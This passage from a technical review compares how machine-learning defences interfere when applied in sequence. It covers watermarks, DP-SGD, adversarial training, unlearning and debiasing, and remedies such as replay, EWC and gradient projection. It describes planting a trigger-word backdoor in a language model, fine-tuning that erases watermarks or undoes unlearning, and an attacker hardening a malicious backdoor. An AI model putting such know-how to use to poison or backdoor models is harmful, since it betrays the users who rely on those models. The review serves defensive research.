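The evidence on order is easier to interpret because the same tools appear in both orders. With only the outlier filter and the watermark, order made no difference. When adversarial training or pruning followed, watermark accuracy was more than 5% higher if the filter had run first. This may be because a filter applied after the watermark discards some of the marked images as outliers. The remaining images might be enough for a watermark on its own, but not for one that must withstand another defence.

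Def\Con can't predict this effect because it checks combinations of three or more defences in pairs and reports a conflict if any pair conflicts. The watermark conflicts with pruning regardless of the order of the first two tools, so Def\Con reports a conflict for both orders, even though one preserves more of the watermark.

Sharma and colleagues also report interference in over 95% of combinations that include a defence applied before or during training, and they infer that later defences combine more easily. That figure needs caution because they count improvements as interference, and their 2% threshold is below the 3% they describe as typical variation between runs. They also report that adding a fingerprint or an explanation tool to a combination of five defences improved its adversarial accuracy by more than 5%. Neither addition changes the network, so variation between runs or a difference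 in the evaluation is a more likely cause.

The results for differential privacy may not apply to models with a strict privacy budget, because Landseer's private models used ε = 50. At that value, one person's record can change the probability of a result by a factor of up to about 5 × 10²¹, which is almost no privacy guarantee.

### Which results bear on the ten pairs

No row in either table pairs two defences that both act during training, so Landseer does not test the forgetting rule either. The four closest rows combine the same goals but at different stages.

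| Untested pair | Nearest pair in Landseer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, DP-SGD | Adversarial training, then differential privacy at deployment | Conflict |
| Adversarial training, DP-SGD | DP-SGD, then a post-training robustness tool | Conflict |
| Adversarial training, fine-tuning against backdoors | Adversarial training, then pruning | Conflict |
| DP-SGD, fine-tuning against backdoors | DP-SGD, then pruning | No conflict |

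The three conflicts make it more plausible that the corresponding in-training defences would also conflict, but they can't show that one would overwrite the other. The last row gives a little evidence against predicting that every pair will conflict. Def\Con correctly predicted that the pair in that row, which is missing from Duddu and colleagues' experiments, would be compatible.

Landseer would need to be changed to run the ten pairs as sequences. Its in-training modules take a dataset and a network design and return a trained model, so a second in-training module would start with new weights instead of continuing from the first module's model. Only its post-training modules take a trained model and return a modified one.

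### Amulet

Amulet, the Python library by Waheed and colleagues, is better suited to this. Its defences take a model as input, and the example code for adversarial training returns a defended model that the user can pass to the next step. A researcher could adversarially train a network, pass it to the DP-SGD module, and measure adversarial accuracy before, between and after the two steps. The library also includes a fairness method, which trains the classifier against a second network that predicts a person's group from the classifier's output. With these three modules, a researcher could try versions of three of the ten pairs.

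Waheed and colleagues built Amulet to study how a defence affects unrelated risks, and they did not test pairs of defences. But one of their experiments is directly relevant to Def\Con's fourth question, whether D2 suppresses the risk that D1 relies on. They planted a backdoor in a language model with three billion weights by adding a trigger word to some of its 67,349 training sentences, and compared ordinary training with DP-SGD. The table shows how often the trigger produced the attacker's chosen label.

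| Sentences with the trigger | Ordinary training | DP-SGD, ε = 8 | DP-SGD, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

Def\Con's table of defences has a plain "yes" for DP-SGD on this question, but here the answer changed from yes to no as the number of marked sentences rose. Limiting each record's influence does not stop the effects of many similar records from adding up, as with the dataset watermark that survived DP-SGD in Szyller and Asokan's experiments. Def\Con predicted that DP-SGD would suppress that watermark, which was its only error among the known pairs.

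The marked sentences were in the data throughout this training, so the experiment tests suppression, not forgetting. To test forgetting, a researcher would have to confirm that each Amulet module continues training from the weights it receives. A module that trained from scratch would remove any first defence, whatever the second one was.

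## Sequences of defences in language models

The classifier experiments did not test the ten in-training pairs as sequences, but researchers have run a test close to the missing one on language models. In May 2026, Meng and colleagues published ConflictEval, an evaluation that applies one defence after another in 144 combinations. It appears to be the largest direct test of its kind.

### Six defences on six models

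The defences address three risks: harmful answers, leaks of training data, and stereotyping. All six change the model's weights.

| Defence | Risk | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| DPO (direct preference optimisation) | Harmful answers | Trains on pairs of answers to make the safe one more probable than the unsafe one |
| CAT (continuous adversarial training) | Harmful answers | Trains the model to stay safe when an attack alters the numbers that represent the prompt |
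| NPO (negative preference optimisation) | Leaks | Lowers the probability of the answers the model should forget |
| RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) | Leaks | Changes how the model internally represents the content it should forget |
| Unbias | Stereotyping | Unlearns stereotypical associations and keeps anti-stereotypical ones |
| TV (task vector) | Stereotyping | Finds the weight change that makes a copy more biased, then moves the model's weights the opposite way |

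Meng and colleagues took a smaller and a larger model from each of three families, Llama, Gemma and Qwen. The models are small by current standards, with between one and eight billion weights. Before adding any defence, the researchers fine-tuned each model on questions and answers about invented authors to produce M0, so that the privacy defences would have something specific to remove. Any of the six defences can come first, followed by any of the four that address a different risk, which gives 24 sequences per model.

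They scored M0, M1 and M2 on the same tests, with higher scores meaning more risk. The safety score is the share of 404 harmful requests that drew a harmful answer, as rated by a separate model. For answers about invented authors, the privacy score measures how much of the end of each answer the model still predicts exactly. The fairness score comes from pairs of sentences, one stereotypical and one anti-stereotypical. It is 0 if the model prefers the stereotypical sentence half the time, and 1 if it always or never does.

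The relative regression rate then gives the fraction of the first defence's gain that the second one reversed. Unbias lowered the fairness risk of the larger Llama model from 0.3419 to 0.0927, and CAT then raised it to 0.2730:

(0.2730 − 0.0927) / (0.3419 − 0.0927) = 0.1803 / 0.2492 ≈ 0.72

The model started 17 percentage points away from an even split between the two kinds of sentence, came within five points of it, and ended almost 14 points away.

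A sequence counts as a conflict if the second defence lowers the risk it targets while the risk targeted by the first defence rises, even slightly. Szyller and Asokan used much looser limits, so their conflict rate is not comparable with this one.

### How often the first defence lost ground

By this definition, 57 of the 144 sequences were conflicts. The last two columns of the table leave out small changes.

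| First defence | Sequences | Conflicts | Over a tenth of the gain reversed | Risk fell further, by over a tenth of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 48 | 30 | 20 | 12 |
| Safety | 48 | 18 | 10 | 23 |
| Privacy | 48 | 9 | 1 | 20 |
| All | 144 | 57 | 31 | 55 |

Almost half of the conflicts reversed less than a tenth of the first defence's gain, and the smallest reversed 0.04% of it. In 81 sequences, the second defence lowered the first risk further, and large improvements were more common than large losses. A developer therefore has no reason to assume that adding a second defence to a language model will damage the first.

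The most extreme improvement came when TV followed DPO on the larger Qwen model. The rate was −2.86, meaning that the stereotyping defence lowered the safety risk by almost three times as much as the safety defence had. DPO's gain must have been modest, at most 26 percentage points, because the risk can't fall below zero. Most of the defended models stayed close to their original scores on a test of general knowledge, which suggests that they didn't give fewer harmful answers just because they had become worse at answering anything.

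Fairness defences were weakened most often, largely because of CAT. When applied second, CAT reversed part of the fairness gain in all 12 sequences, while the other three defences did so in 18 of 36. The table gives the relative regression rate for CAT and DPO, which have the same purpose. Model sizes are in billions of weights (B).

| Sequence | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Gemma 2B | Gemma 7B | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 7B |
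|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbias, then CAT | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Unbias, then DPO | −0.28 | −0.18 | 0.40 | −0.30 | 0.05 | −0.08 |
| TV, then CAT | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.19 | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| TV, then DPO | 0.09 | 0.00 | −0.44 | 0.16 | 0.02 | −0.01 |
| NPO, then CAT | 0.05 | −0.66 | 0.04 | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.05 |
| RMU, then CAT | 0.05 | −0.25 | −0.06 | −0.18 | −0.36 | −0.13 |

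CAT reversed between 30% and 72% of the debiasing achieved by Unbias. DPO usually did no harm, so the aim of the second defence can't explain the loss. One obvious difference is the learning rate, which was 200 times higher for CAT (0.0002) than for DPO (0.000001) and probably moved the weights much further. If that larger movement caused the loss, unrelated fine-tuning at CAT's learning rate should also undo the debiasing, which would be simple to test.

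Distance can't be the whole explanation, though, because CAT did little harm to the two privacy defences. Their gains fell by more than 10% in only one case, when TV followed NPO on the smallest Llama model and the loss was 12.5%.

This is surprising, since a short round of training on Wikipedia undid RMU's biology unlearning in McKinney and colleagues' experiments. It may matter that the biology test was multiple choice, whereas ConflictEval's privacy score depends on predicting the exact wording. A model could recover some of what it knew about an invented author without being able to reproduce the exact sentence.

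The privacy score may also have reached its minimum. On both Gemma models, three of the four defences that followed NPO left it exactly unchanged. Three different kinds of training are more likely to have left the score at its minimum than to have left the model unchanged.

### The same pair in another order or another model

On the smallest Llama model, applying RMU after DPO reversed 31% of the safety gain. Applying DPO after RMU lowered the privacy risk slightly further, giving a reversal rate of −0.06. Testing one order therefore can't replace testing the other.

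These two rates concern different protections, so a developer choosing between the two orders would need to compare both risks at the end of both sequences. Swapping the order doesn't always help. On the larger Gemma model, CAT undid 30% of Unbias's gain when applied second, and Unbias undid 41% of CAT's.

The effect of a sequence also varies between models. Applying NPO after DPO reversed 70% of the safety gain on the smaller Gemma model, but on the larger one, the share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 26.7% to 14.4%. NPO reduced the privacy risk in both.

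Across all the sequences, the smaller models had 34 conflicts and the larger ones 23. This fits Marek and colleagues' finding that larger models forgot less under the same penalty, but the comparison covers only three models of each size, and the two Gemma models come from different generations.

### One run per sequence

Meng and colleagues trained each sequence once. They present their counts as a record of these particular runs, not as an estimate of how often the same sequences would conflict with different random seeds. They average the safety scores over three seeds, but these seeds only vary the answers a finished model gives.

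An earlier version of their paper, which covers the same defences and models, gives some idea of how stable the results are. It reports 56 conflicts, almost the same total as the current version. Fairness-first sequences again had the most, with 31. Privacy-first sequences came second with 13 and safety-first sequences third with 12, compared with 9 and 18 in the current version.

Results for individual sequences changed much more between versions. In the earlier version, RMU more than cancelled the effect of Unbias on the smaller Qwen model, with a rate of 1.11, but the rate is 0.03 in the current version. For NPO after DPO on the smaller Gemma model, the rate was −0.04 in the earlier version, compared with the 70% loss described above.

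The fairness-first sequences are better for comparing the two versions, because both versions use distance from an even split to score them. The versions agree on the direction of the change in 11 of the 12 sequences where CAT came second. They agree in 16 of the 36 sequences with other second defences, slightly fewer than the 18 expected by chance.

Chance may not explain all of the disagreement, because the versions are not exact repeats and even the undefended models score somewhat differently. Still, the evidence that CAT undoes debiasing is much stronger than the evidence for any other pair that applies a fairness defence first. A developer would need to repeat the training several times to find out what one of those other pairs does.

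### Tracing the loss through the activations

As a language model processes text, each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each word fragment and passes them to the next layer. Meng and colleagues suspected that a first defence works partly by shifting these activations and that a second defence can shift them back. They tested this idea in four steps on 11 sequences of defences, in which protection had weakened, held or improved.

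1. **Find a risk direction.** For each layer of M0, they averaged the activations on risky material and subtracted the average on a harmless counterpart. For safety, they compared harmful requests with harmless ones. For privacy, they used original answers about the invented authors and altered versions, and for fairness they used stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences. Scaled to a length of one, the difference is the direction u.
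2. **Check that the direction affects behaviour.** They pushed M0's activations a little way forwards and backwards along u. They kept a direction only if the forward push made risky text more probable than the backward push did.
3. **Restore the earlier activation.** They ran the defended model, M1, and returned the part of its activation that lies along u to its value in M0.
4. **Follow the second defence.** They measured whether the second defence moved the activations back along u or further in the direction the first defence had taken.

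The third step replaces the activation h(M1) with

h(M1) − u uᵀ[h(M1) − h(M0)]

The term in square brackets is the whole change the defence made at that layer. Multiplying it by u uᵀ keeps only the part along u, and the subtraction removes that part. If risky text then becomes more probable, the defence depended at least partly on the change along u.

Suppose the activation along u is 5 in M0 and 2 in M1. Restoring the activation means setting it back to 5. If it is 4 in M2, the second defence has undone two thirds of the shift. If it is 1, the second defence has increased the shift.

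The direction of the second shift fits the outcome in all 11 sequences, although in one of them the two defences shared no relevant layers. Meng and colleagues conclude only that pushing the activations back is one possible way a conflict can arise.

Their caution is justified, because they chose the 11 sequences from results they already had and measured the probability of risky text instead of judging complete answers. More importantly, restoring the activations in M1 shows what the first defence relied on, but it doesn't show that the second defence's shift caused the loss. A model that has become more stereotyped will probably have more stereotyped activations, whatever the cause. Better evidence for a causal link is that penalising such shifts during training reduced the loss in six conflicting sequences.

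The earlier version of the paper offers a broader but cruder check, using the weights of all 144 sequences. It projects the second defence's weight change onto the first one's:

score = (d₂ · d₁) / ‖d₁‖

Here d₁ and d₂ are the changes that the two defences made to the weights. A negative score means that the second change partly reversed the first. More negative scores tended to go with larger losses, but the rank correlation was moderate (−0.51) and left most of the variation unexplained.

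Neither check distinguishes opposition from drift, because training unrelated to the first defence could accidentally push the activations or weights that the defence changed back towards their earlier values.

### One defence at a time

Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025) ran a simpler experiment in *One Risk Down, Another Up*, adding a single defence to each model and measuring its effect on other risks. They applied six defences to three of ConflictEval's models, the smallest and largest Llama and the smaller Gemma, which gave 18 defended models. Five of the defences were the same as ConflictEval's, and Safe Unlearning replaced CAT.

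Each had six scores for risks that the defence was not meant to reduce. The researchers excluded 11 comparisons in which the risk was too small to measure a meaningful relative change, which left 97. The other risk rose significantly in 42 of these and fell in 37. They call the rises conflicts and the falls synergies, but "conflict" here does not mean the loss of an earlier defence, because they had not given the models one.

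Their significance test uses five sets of answers from each model, so it shows that two finished models differ but not that training the same defence again would have the same effect.

The results also depend on how researchers measure a risk. Safe Unlearning made the smallest Llama model 31% less likely to comply with direct requests for private information. But when the researchers tried to extract real email addresses from it, their success rate rose by 13%. A developer who checked an earlier privacy defence only with direct requests could conclude that it had improved.

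The researchers also examined 14 defended models released by other developers. Of 69 comparisons, 41 were conflicts and only eight were synergies, so the side effects are not limited to the researchers' own training runs.

This study does involve a sequence in one respect, because the main experiment used instruction-following models that their makers had already trained to refuse harmful requests. When a privacy defence makes such a model more willing to help with a crime, it may be eroding that earlier safety training. Nobody can calculate a relative regression rate for that training, because the study has no scores from before it.

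*Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken safety training. A control is therefore needed to show whether the defence itself is responsible. Meng, Cong and colleagues ran one for four cases, fine-tuning the original models on school mathematics problems with the same learning rate, batch size and number of steps as the defence.

| Defence and model | Risk | Change after the defence | Change after mathematics |
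|---|---|---|---|
| NPO, Llama 1B | Compliance with harmful requests | +35.2% | −5.8% |
| Unbias, Llama 1B | Disagreement with human privacy norms | +35.7% | +10.1% |
| Unbias, Llama 8B | Disagreement with human privacy norms | +19.6% | −12.5% |
| TV, Gemma 2B | Compliance with harmful requests | +56.3% | +19.9% |

The mathematics training reproduced about a third of the increase in two cases and none of it in the other two. The defences therefore had an effect beyond that of general fine-tuning of the same size, at least for these four cases and this one control task. The same comparison would be useful for ConflictEval, especially for CAT.

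The team also ran a more direct causal test than ConflictEval's. They looked for neurons that raise one risk and lower the other when their activation increases. In five cases where a defence had raised another risk, they reset between 52 and 165 of these neurons to their activations in the original model. This reversed between 21.5% and 94.8% of the increase in that risk. In the four clearest cases, resetting the same number of similar neurons not linked to the risks had almost no effect. As in ConflictEval, they measured risk by the probability of a telltale word, such as "Sure" at the start of an answer to a harmful request.

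These single-defence results need far fewer training runs than tests of sequences, but they don't seem to predict what happens in a sequence. Used alone, fairness defences raised a privacy risk in 14 of 17 comparisons, but in ConflictEval they weakened an earlier privacy defence in only one of 24 sequences. Safety defences used alone mostly reduced unfairness, with eight synergies and two conflicts, but they increased it in 17 of 24 sequences when applied after a fairness defence.

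Part of the gap comes from the choice of defences and tests. CAT accounts for 12 of those 17 conflicts, and the single-defence study didn't include it. The privacy tests also measure quite different things. But even with identical tests, a model that has just had its bias reduced has a score close to the ideal, so a change to its weights can worsen that score more than it could in a model whose bias hasn't been reduced.

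### What carries over to classifiers

ConflictEval's design, scoring the first defence at M0, M1 and M2, is the most useful part to borrow. The method works for any property with a test score, so a researcher could use it for all the untested classifier pairs except those where differential privacy comes first.

The results also count against applying Def\Con's forgetting rule too broadly. The rule predicts a conflict when a later defence makes a global change at the same stage. Most of ConflictEval's sequences come close to meeting that condition, yet fewer than half were conflicts, even under a definition that counts the slightest loss. The rule might still be right for classifiers, but it would have to be tested on them.

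The conflict rates don't transfer to classifiers, because the two sets of defences have little in common beyond their names. Privacy in ConflictEval means forgetting particular answers, whereas DP-SGD provides a mathematical limit on privacy loss. Fairness in ConflictEval concerns the model's preference between sentences rather than its error rates across groups. CAT is the closest to a classifier defence because it also trains on attacked inputs, but it teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, not to label altered images correctly. None of the six defences is a watermark, so the experiments don't show whether an owner's mark would survive.

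The models also differ. A language model has learned from a wide range of text before anyone adds a defence, and the defences adjust behaviour it largely already has. Duddu and colleagues' small clothing classifier learned its task and its watermark together, from 60,000 images. A second step might do more damage in the classifier because the network has less spare capacity, or it might do less because the task is much narrower.

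CAT's effect on debiasing suggests an experiment in which researchers train a face classifier with a fairness penalty, then fine-tune some copies on attacked images and others on clean ones, at several learning rates.

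## Ways to keep the first defence

Drift, opposition, incompatibility and a voided guarantee need different remedies. A developer can change how the second step is trained, design the first defence to withstand later training, or change the plan of applying one after the other. Most of the evidence comes from work on preserving language models' safety training during ordinary fine-tuning. Few experiments try to preserve one defence while adding another.

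### Replay

Replay mixes training examples from the first defence into the second step's training data. For a watermark, these examples are the secret images with the owner's labels. For adversarial training, they are earlier photographs, which the developer perturbs again as the weights change. Any update that damages the first defence then raises the training loss.

*Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* compares two ways of using the replayed examples. Two language models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, learned code, German summaries and science questions in turn, with 5,000 examples per task. Each task also included the same 500 replayed examples, of which 350 were harmful requests with refusals and 150 were harmless requests with helpful answers. The training loss was

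loss = loss on the new task + β · (loss on the replayed answers) + α · (mean squared gap between new and old logits on the replayed examples)

Setting α to zero trains the model on the supplied answers, while setting β to zero trains it only to keep the outputs it had before any of the fine-tuning.

On Mistral, training on the supplied answers brought the success rate of harmful requests to an average of 51.1 percentage points below the original model's, but the model also refused 53.4 points more of the harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. Matching the old logits had much smaller effects. The success rate of harmful requests fell by 5.4 points, and refusals of harmless requests rose by 5.1. The contrast was the same on Llama. Training on supplied answers therefore amounts to a new round of safety training, and a developer who measured only harmful answers would mistake it for excellent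 preservation of the first defence. Scores on the new tasks stayed similar, so the developer could not detect the extra refusals from those either.

In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) compared several ways a company could preserve a model's safety training while fine-tuning the model on data that customers upload. Models fine-tuned with these methods consistently complied with fewer harmful requests than models given standard fine-tuning. Replay with stored logits worked best across three tasks and three model families.

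Replay would also suit a watermark if the owner runs the fine-tuning, because the owner can replay the secret images without showing them to the client. A client who trains alone would need those images from the owner, and could then also use them to train the watermark away.

Replay is harder to use for adversarial robustness. *Towards Adversarially Robust Continual Learning* (2023) describes forgetting robustness as inevitable when a network learns tasks one after another with adversarial training, and proposes a replay method meant to preserve the old boundaries between classes. *Adversarial Robust Memory-Based Continual Learner* (2023) reports that adversarial training on all the data made networks forget clean images from earlier tasks faster, while attacking only the stored images slowed this forgetting. It also reports that a small store of old images gave gradients that pointed in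 quite different directions from those of a network trained on all the data together, which lowered robustness.

Replaying data from the first step during the second works against drift, where the network has room for both properties. In cases of opposition, where the two properties conflict, replay can defeat the second step. For example, if a client fine-tunes on clean images to remove backdoors, replaying the stamped images with the owner's labels puts the backdoor back.

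### A penalty on the weights that matter

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, needs no stored examples during the second step. It penalises changes to the weights that D1 depends on most:

loss = L2(θ) + (λ/2) · Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ1ᵢ)²

The sum runs over all the weights, θ1ᵢ is the value of weight i in M1, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Fᵢ is the Fisher information, which approximates the curvature of L1 along weight i. The developer has to store two extra numbers per weight, θ1ᵢ and Fᵢ.

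An owner could compute F from the secret images and give a client only the result. That would keep the images secret, but a dishonest client could use F to see which weights hold the watermark. λ may also have to be very large, because Fisher information comes from squared gradients, which are tiny for a watermark that the network has memorised almost perfectly.

In the two-weight example, the curvatures of L1 are 4 and 0.1, and we can use them as F. With λ = 1, the second step minimises

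0.5(a² + b²) + 0.5[4(a − 1)² + 0.1(b − 1)²]

Setting the slope for each weight to zero gives a = 4/5 = 0.8 and b = 0.1/1.1 = 0.09.

| Second step | Final weights (a, b) | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | (0, 0) | 2.05 | 0 |
| Equal penalty on both weights, strength 3.1 | (0.76, 0.76) | 0.12 | 0.57 |
| Curvature-weighted penalty, strength 1 | (0.8, 0.09) | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| Weight a frozen | (1, 0) | 0.05 | 0.50 |
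| Gradient projection, learning rate 0.1 | (0.96, 0.38) | 0.02 | 0.53 |

The two penalties protect D1 equally well, but the equal-weighted penalty also limits changes to b, which D1 barely depends on, so L2 ends much higher. Raising the strength of the curvature-weighted penalty to 2.4 lowers L1 to 0.05, the same as freezing a, with L2 at 0.43 instead of 0.50.

In every protected run, at least one of the two losses stays above its minimum, because no weights minimise both L1 and this L2. With the alternative objective, L2 = 0.5(a + b)², the two losses nearly share a minimum. EWC's curvature-weighted penalty at strength 1 then takes the weights to (0.96, −0.78), where L1 is 0.16 and L2 is 0.02. EWC can therefore correct most of the damage when the cause is drift.

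The example makes EWC look better than it is, because the penalty here exactly equals L1. In a real network, the penalty treats each weight separately and is accurate only near M1. In Alssum and colleagues' comparison, replay with stored logits outperformed EWC.

### Freezing and gradient projection

Freezing layers adds no computation and needs none of D1's examples, but the developer has to know where D1 is stored. In Shafahi and colleagues' experiments, freezing the features preserved most of the transferable robustness, but Duddu and colleagues' watermark disappeared even though only the last layers changed. A mark that the owner reads from the weights of a single layer stays fully intact if that layer is frozen.

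Gradient projection leaves every weight free but removes the part of each update that would harm D1. Let g₁ be the gradient of L1 on some stored examples and g₂ the gradient of L2. When the two conflict, meaning that g₁ᵀg₂ is negative, the developer replaces g₂ with

g₂ − (g₂ᵀg₁ / ‖g₁‖²) · g₁

The new gradient is at right angles to g₁. This prevents the loss on the stored examples from rising only when the steps are very small, though Alssum and colleagues describe it as ensuring that the loss does not rise. In the two-weight example, g₁ is zero at the start, so projection does not change the first update, and L1 rises to 0.02. Projection then keeps L1 close to that value.

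One gradient describes a single direction, whereas a defence may depend on many. *Improving Data-aware and Parameter-aware Robustness for Continual Learning* (2024) uses a version that protects several at once. The developer runs a sample of data through the network, records what each layer computes, and uses singular value decomposition to find the k directions that account for most of it. With those directions as the columns of a matrix M, each update uses

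g − M Mᵀ g

A layer multiplies its inputs by its weights, so a weight update at right angles to all the old inputs doesn't change the layer's outputs for them. Protecting more input directions preserves more of the old behaviour but leaves fewer directions for learning the new task.

In *Maintaining Adversarial Robustness in Continuous Learning*, Ru, Cao and colleagues (2024) used projection to stabilise the gradients of old examples while a classifier learned new tasks. They combined it with defences that smooth those gradients. On four benchmarks, including one that splits CIFAR-100 into successive tasks, robustness declined more slowly than with other methods, even under strong attacks. The later steps were new classification tasks, so the result does not cover adding a second defence such as DP-SGD.

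*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) reverses the idea by projecting the gradients of safety training to protect a language model's general abilities. It describes the overhead as light compared with large-scale replay, although the developer has to recompute the reference gradients periodically. When D2 opposes D1, projection has the same problem as replay, because it removes the part of the gradient that makes D2 work.

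### Penalising reversal in the activations

Meng and colleagues designed Conflict-Triggered Directional Retention (CTDR) for the kind of conflict that ConflictEval revealed, in which the second defence pushes a language model's activations back to where they were before the first. CTDR penalises only movement in that direction.

For an example x and a layer ℓ, let a(x) be how far the first defence moved the activation along the risk direction, and let b(x) be how far the second defence has moved it since. The training loss is

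L_D2 + λ · Σ over layers of w_ℓ · ( Σ over x of [−a(x) b(x)]₊² ) / ( Σ over x of a(x)² )

The symbol [z]₊ means z if z is positive and zero otherwise. A very small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. The weight w_ℓ is larger for layers where restoring the old activation raised the risk more.

Suppose again that an activation along the risk direction is 5 in M0 and 2 in M1, so a = −3. If the second defence raises it to 4, then b = 2, −ab = 6, and the penalty for this example is 36/9 = 4. If the second defence lowers it to 1, then −ab is negative and the penalty is zero, so the second defence can strengthen the first without being penalised.

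Meng and colleagues tested CTDR on six of the conflicts they had already analysed, with λ = 1 each time. The last column shows how much of the second defence's own improvement remained.

| Sequence | Model | Relative regression rate | With CTDR | Second defence's gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, then RMU | Llama 1B | 0.310 | −0.053 | 99.5% |
| DPO, then NPO | Llama 1B | 0.228 | −0.434 | 97.8% |
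| DPO, then NPO | Gemma 2B | 0.697 | 0.000 | 96.9% |
| CAT, then NPO | Gemma 7B | 0.222 | −0.439 | 100.0% |
| NPO, then CAT | Qwen 7B | 0.045 | 0.000 | 100.5% |
| Unbias, then CAT | Qwen 7B | 0.526 | −0.077 | 100.9% |

CTDR removed the loss of the first defence in all six cases while barely weakening the second, so each model could hold both. The last row is the most useful because, of the conflicts ConflictEval reports, CAT's damage to debiasing has the strongest evidence.

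The evidence is still limited because Meng and colleagues trained each sequence once and did not compare CTDR with simpler remedies, such as replay or a lower learning rate for CAT. The examples used in the penalty also come from the same datasets as the risk scores, so part of the improvement may be specific to those datasets.

*Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* also reports that replay with supplied answers made Mistral refuse more harmful requests than matching the old logits did, although replay rotated the model's refusal direction further from the original. On Llama, most refusals survived even when the researchers removed the refusal direction from the activations. Keeping the direction is thus neither necessary nor sufficient for keeping the behaviour. CTDR's choice of layers reduces this problem but doesn't replace a behavioural test.

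The method needs M0 as well as M1, so a client who received only the defended model can't use it. The developer caches both models' activations to avoid running the models again during training. Nobody has tried CTDR on an image classifier. For a stamped watermark, the natural equivalent would be the average difference between the activations for stamped and clean images.

### Marks that resist erasure

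An owner who will not control the second fine-tuning step can strengthen the first defence in advance. Bansal and colleagues proposed in 2022 to add random noise to the weights while the network learns its watermark. If the owner can access the suspect model's weights, this method can certify that the watermark survives any change to them below a certain total size. The certificate does not cover larger changes, and Gan and colleagues point out that the original tests of ordinary fine-tuning used low learning rates.

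The method, which is the "watermark in the objective" from Duddu and colleagues' pruning tests, can also reduce accuracy. Their clothing classifier labelled 91% of test images correctly without it, but only 81% in one set of runs with it and 87% in another.

In 2023, Gan and colleagues approached the problem from the worst case. Fine-tuning that removed a watermark had moved the weights by 14% of their total length, but they found that a move of only 3% was enough in the most damaging direction. They therefore trained the watermark to survive that direction:

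min over θ of [ L(θ, clean data) + α · max over δ of L(θ + δ, watermark data) ]

This has the same form as adversarial training, except that δ changes the weights instead of the image. Its length can be at most a fraction ε of the length of θ, 2% for CIFAR-10. Finding the worst δ exactly is impractical, so they took one step along the gradient of the watermark loss:

δ = ε‖θ‖ · ∇L / ‖∇L‖

The method failed at first because the networks rescale the values in each layer by the average and spread of the current batch, and a batch of watermark images has different statistics from a batch of the clean photographs that a client would use. Rescaling the watermark images by the statistics of a clean batch raised watermark accuracy after fine-tuning from 58.14% to 96.63%.

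The table gives watermark accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 30 passes of fine-tuning and after a pruning method that defenders use against malicious backdoors. All the watermarks started with accuracy above 99%.

| Secret images | Later step | Standard training | Noise on the weights | Worst-case training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs with added text | Fine-tuning | 56.78% | 26.98% | 96.63% |
| Photographs with added text | Pruning | 25.34% | 27.39% | 99.56% |
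| Photographs with added noise | Fine-tuning | 28.38% | 0.13% | 66.54% |
| Photographs with added noise | Pruning | 14.52% | 0.18% | 83.73% |
| House numbers | Fine-tuning | 18.82% | 9.51% | 96.15% |
| House numbers | Pruning | 22.31% | 3.20% | 99.60% |

The column for noise on the weights uses Bansal and colleagues' training but not their certificate, because Gan and colleagues assumed that the owner could only query the suspect model. Worst-case training lowered ordinary accuracy by less than half a point on CIFAR-10, but by between one and three points on a harder set of 100 ImageNet classes. The advantage of worst-case training may also depend on the set-up, since Ngo and colleagues later found it consistently best only on their vision transformer.

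The pruning rows are among the few results for a real pair of defences, a watermark followed by a backdoor defence. The watermark survived pruning, but the results do not show whether pruning would still have removed a malicious backdoor from the same network. An attacker could also use worst-case training to protect a malicious backdoor, so a method that helps owners keep their watermarks may also harm users.

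In *OpenMarkX*, Xue, Zhao and colleagues (2026) extended worst-case training to language models whose weights are public. Their watermark, OpenMark, makes the model slightly favour certain words, depending on the words before them, and the owner checks whether a text contains more favoured words than expected. In their experiments, fine-tuning on ordinary text quickly weakened such a watermark, while fine-tuning on watermarked text preserved it. They concluded that the disfavoured words in ordinary text cause the forgetting.

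They used this to estimate the worst direction. They generated text with the preferences inverted, and defined L_anti as a loss that falls as the model comes to prefer the disfavoured words. Training then minimises

L_watermark + β · [ L_anti(θ) − L_anti(θ − α · ∇L_anti / ‖∇L_anti‖) ]

The bracketed term measures how much one step towards the inverted preferences would lower L_anti. Keeping this term small makes L_anti flat in that direction, so later updates in the same direction erase less of the first defence.

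The next table shows the share of 200-token passages from an eight-billion-weight model that the owner could detect, at a threshold that wrongly flags about 1% of human-written text.

| Change to the model | OpenMark | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 84% |
| 300 steps on mathematics | 43% | 22% |
| 1,500 steps on mathematics | 17% | 8% |
| 300 steps on code | 43% | 41% |
| 1,500 steps on code | 17% | 12% |
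| Averaging halfway with the unmarked model | 28% | 14% |

OpenMark slows the loss but doesn't prevent it. A detection rate of 17% is still useful to an owner with many passages from one source, because about 170 out of 1,000 would pass a test that only about 10 out of 1,000 unmarked passages should pass.

The penalty explains only part of the improvement, since OpenMark also trains the detector together with the model so that the pattern is easier to learn. To separate the two effects, Xue and colleagues trained marked models with and without the penalty, then averaged each one halfway with the unmarked model. The chance that a marked passage scored higher than an unmarked one was 0.82 without the penalty and 0.87 with it, but doubling the penalty's strength lowered that chance to 0.84. Their mathematical guarantee covers L_anti, not detection. It holds only for small changes to the weights,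 and only if the penalty flattens the loss as intended. Each training step takes more computation, but the whole run took about as long as runs with the older methods because it needed fewer steps.

Resistant marks work best against accidental erasure during later training. A client who wants to remove the mark can keep training until it is gone, if they accept the loss of accuracy.

### Changing the plan

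A developer who controls both steps can reverse their order. On the smaller Gemma model, NPO undid 70% of DPO's safety gain when applied after DPO, whereas DPO left NPO's privacy gain unchanged when applied after NPO. Reversing the order takes no extra work if neither step has begun, but the developer has to test both orders, because the new order may damage the other defence instead.

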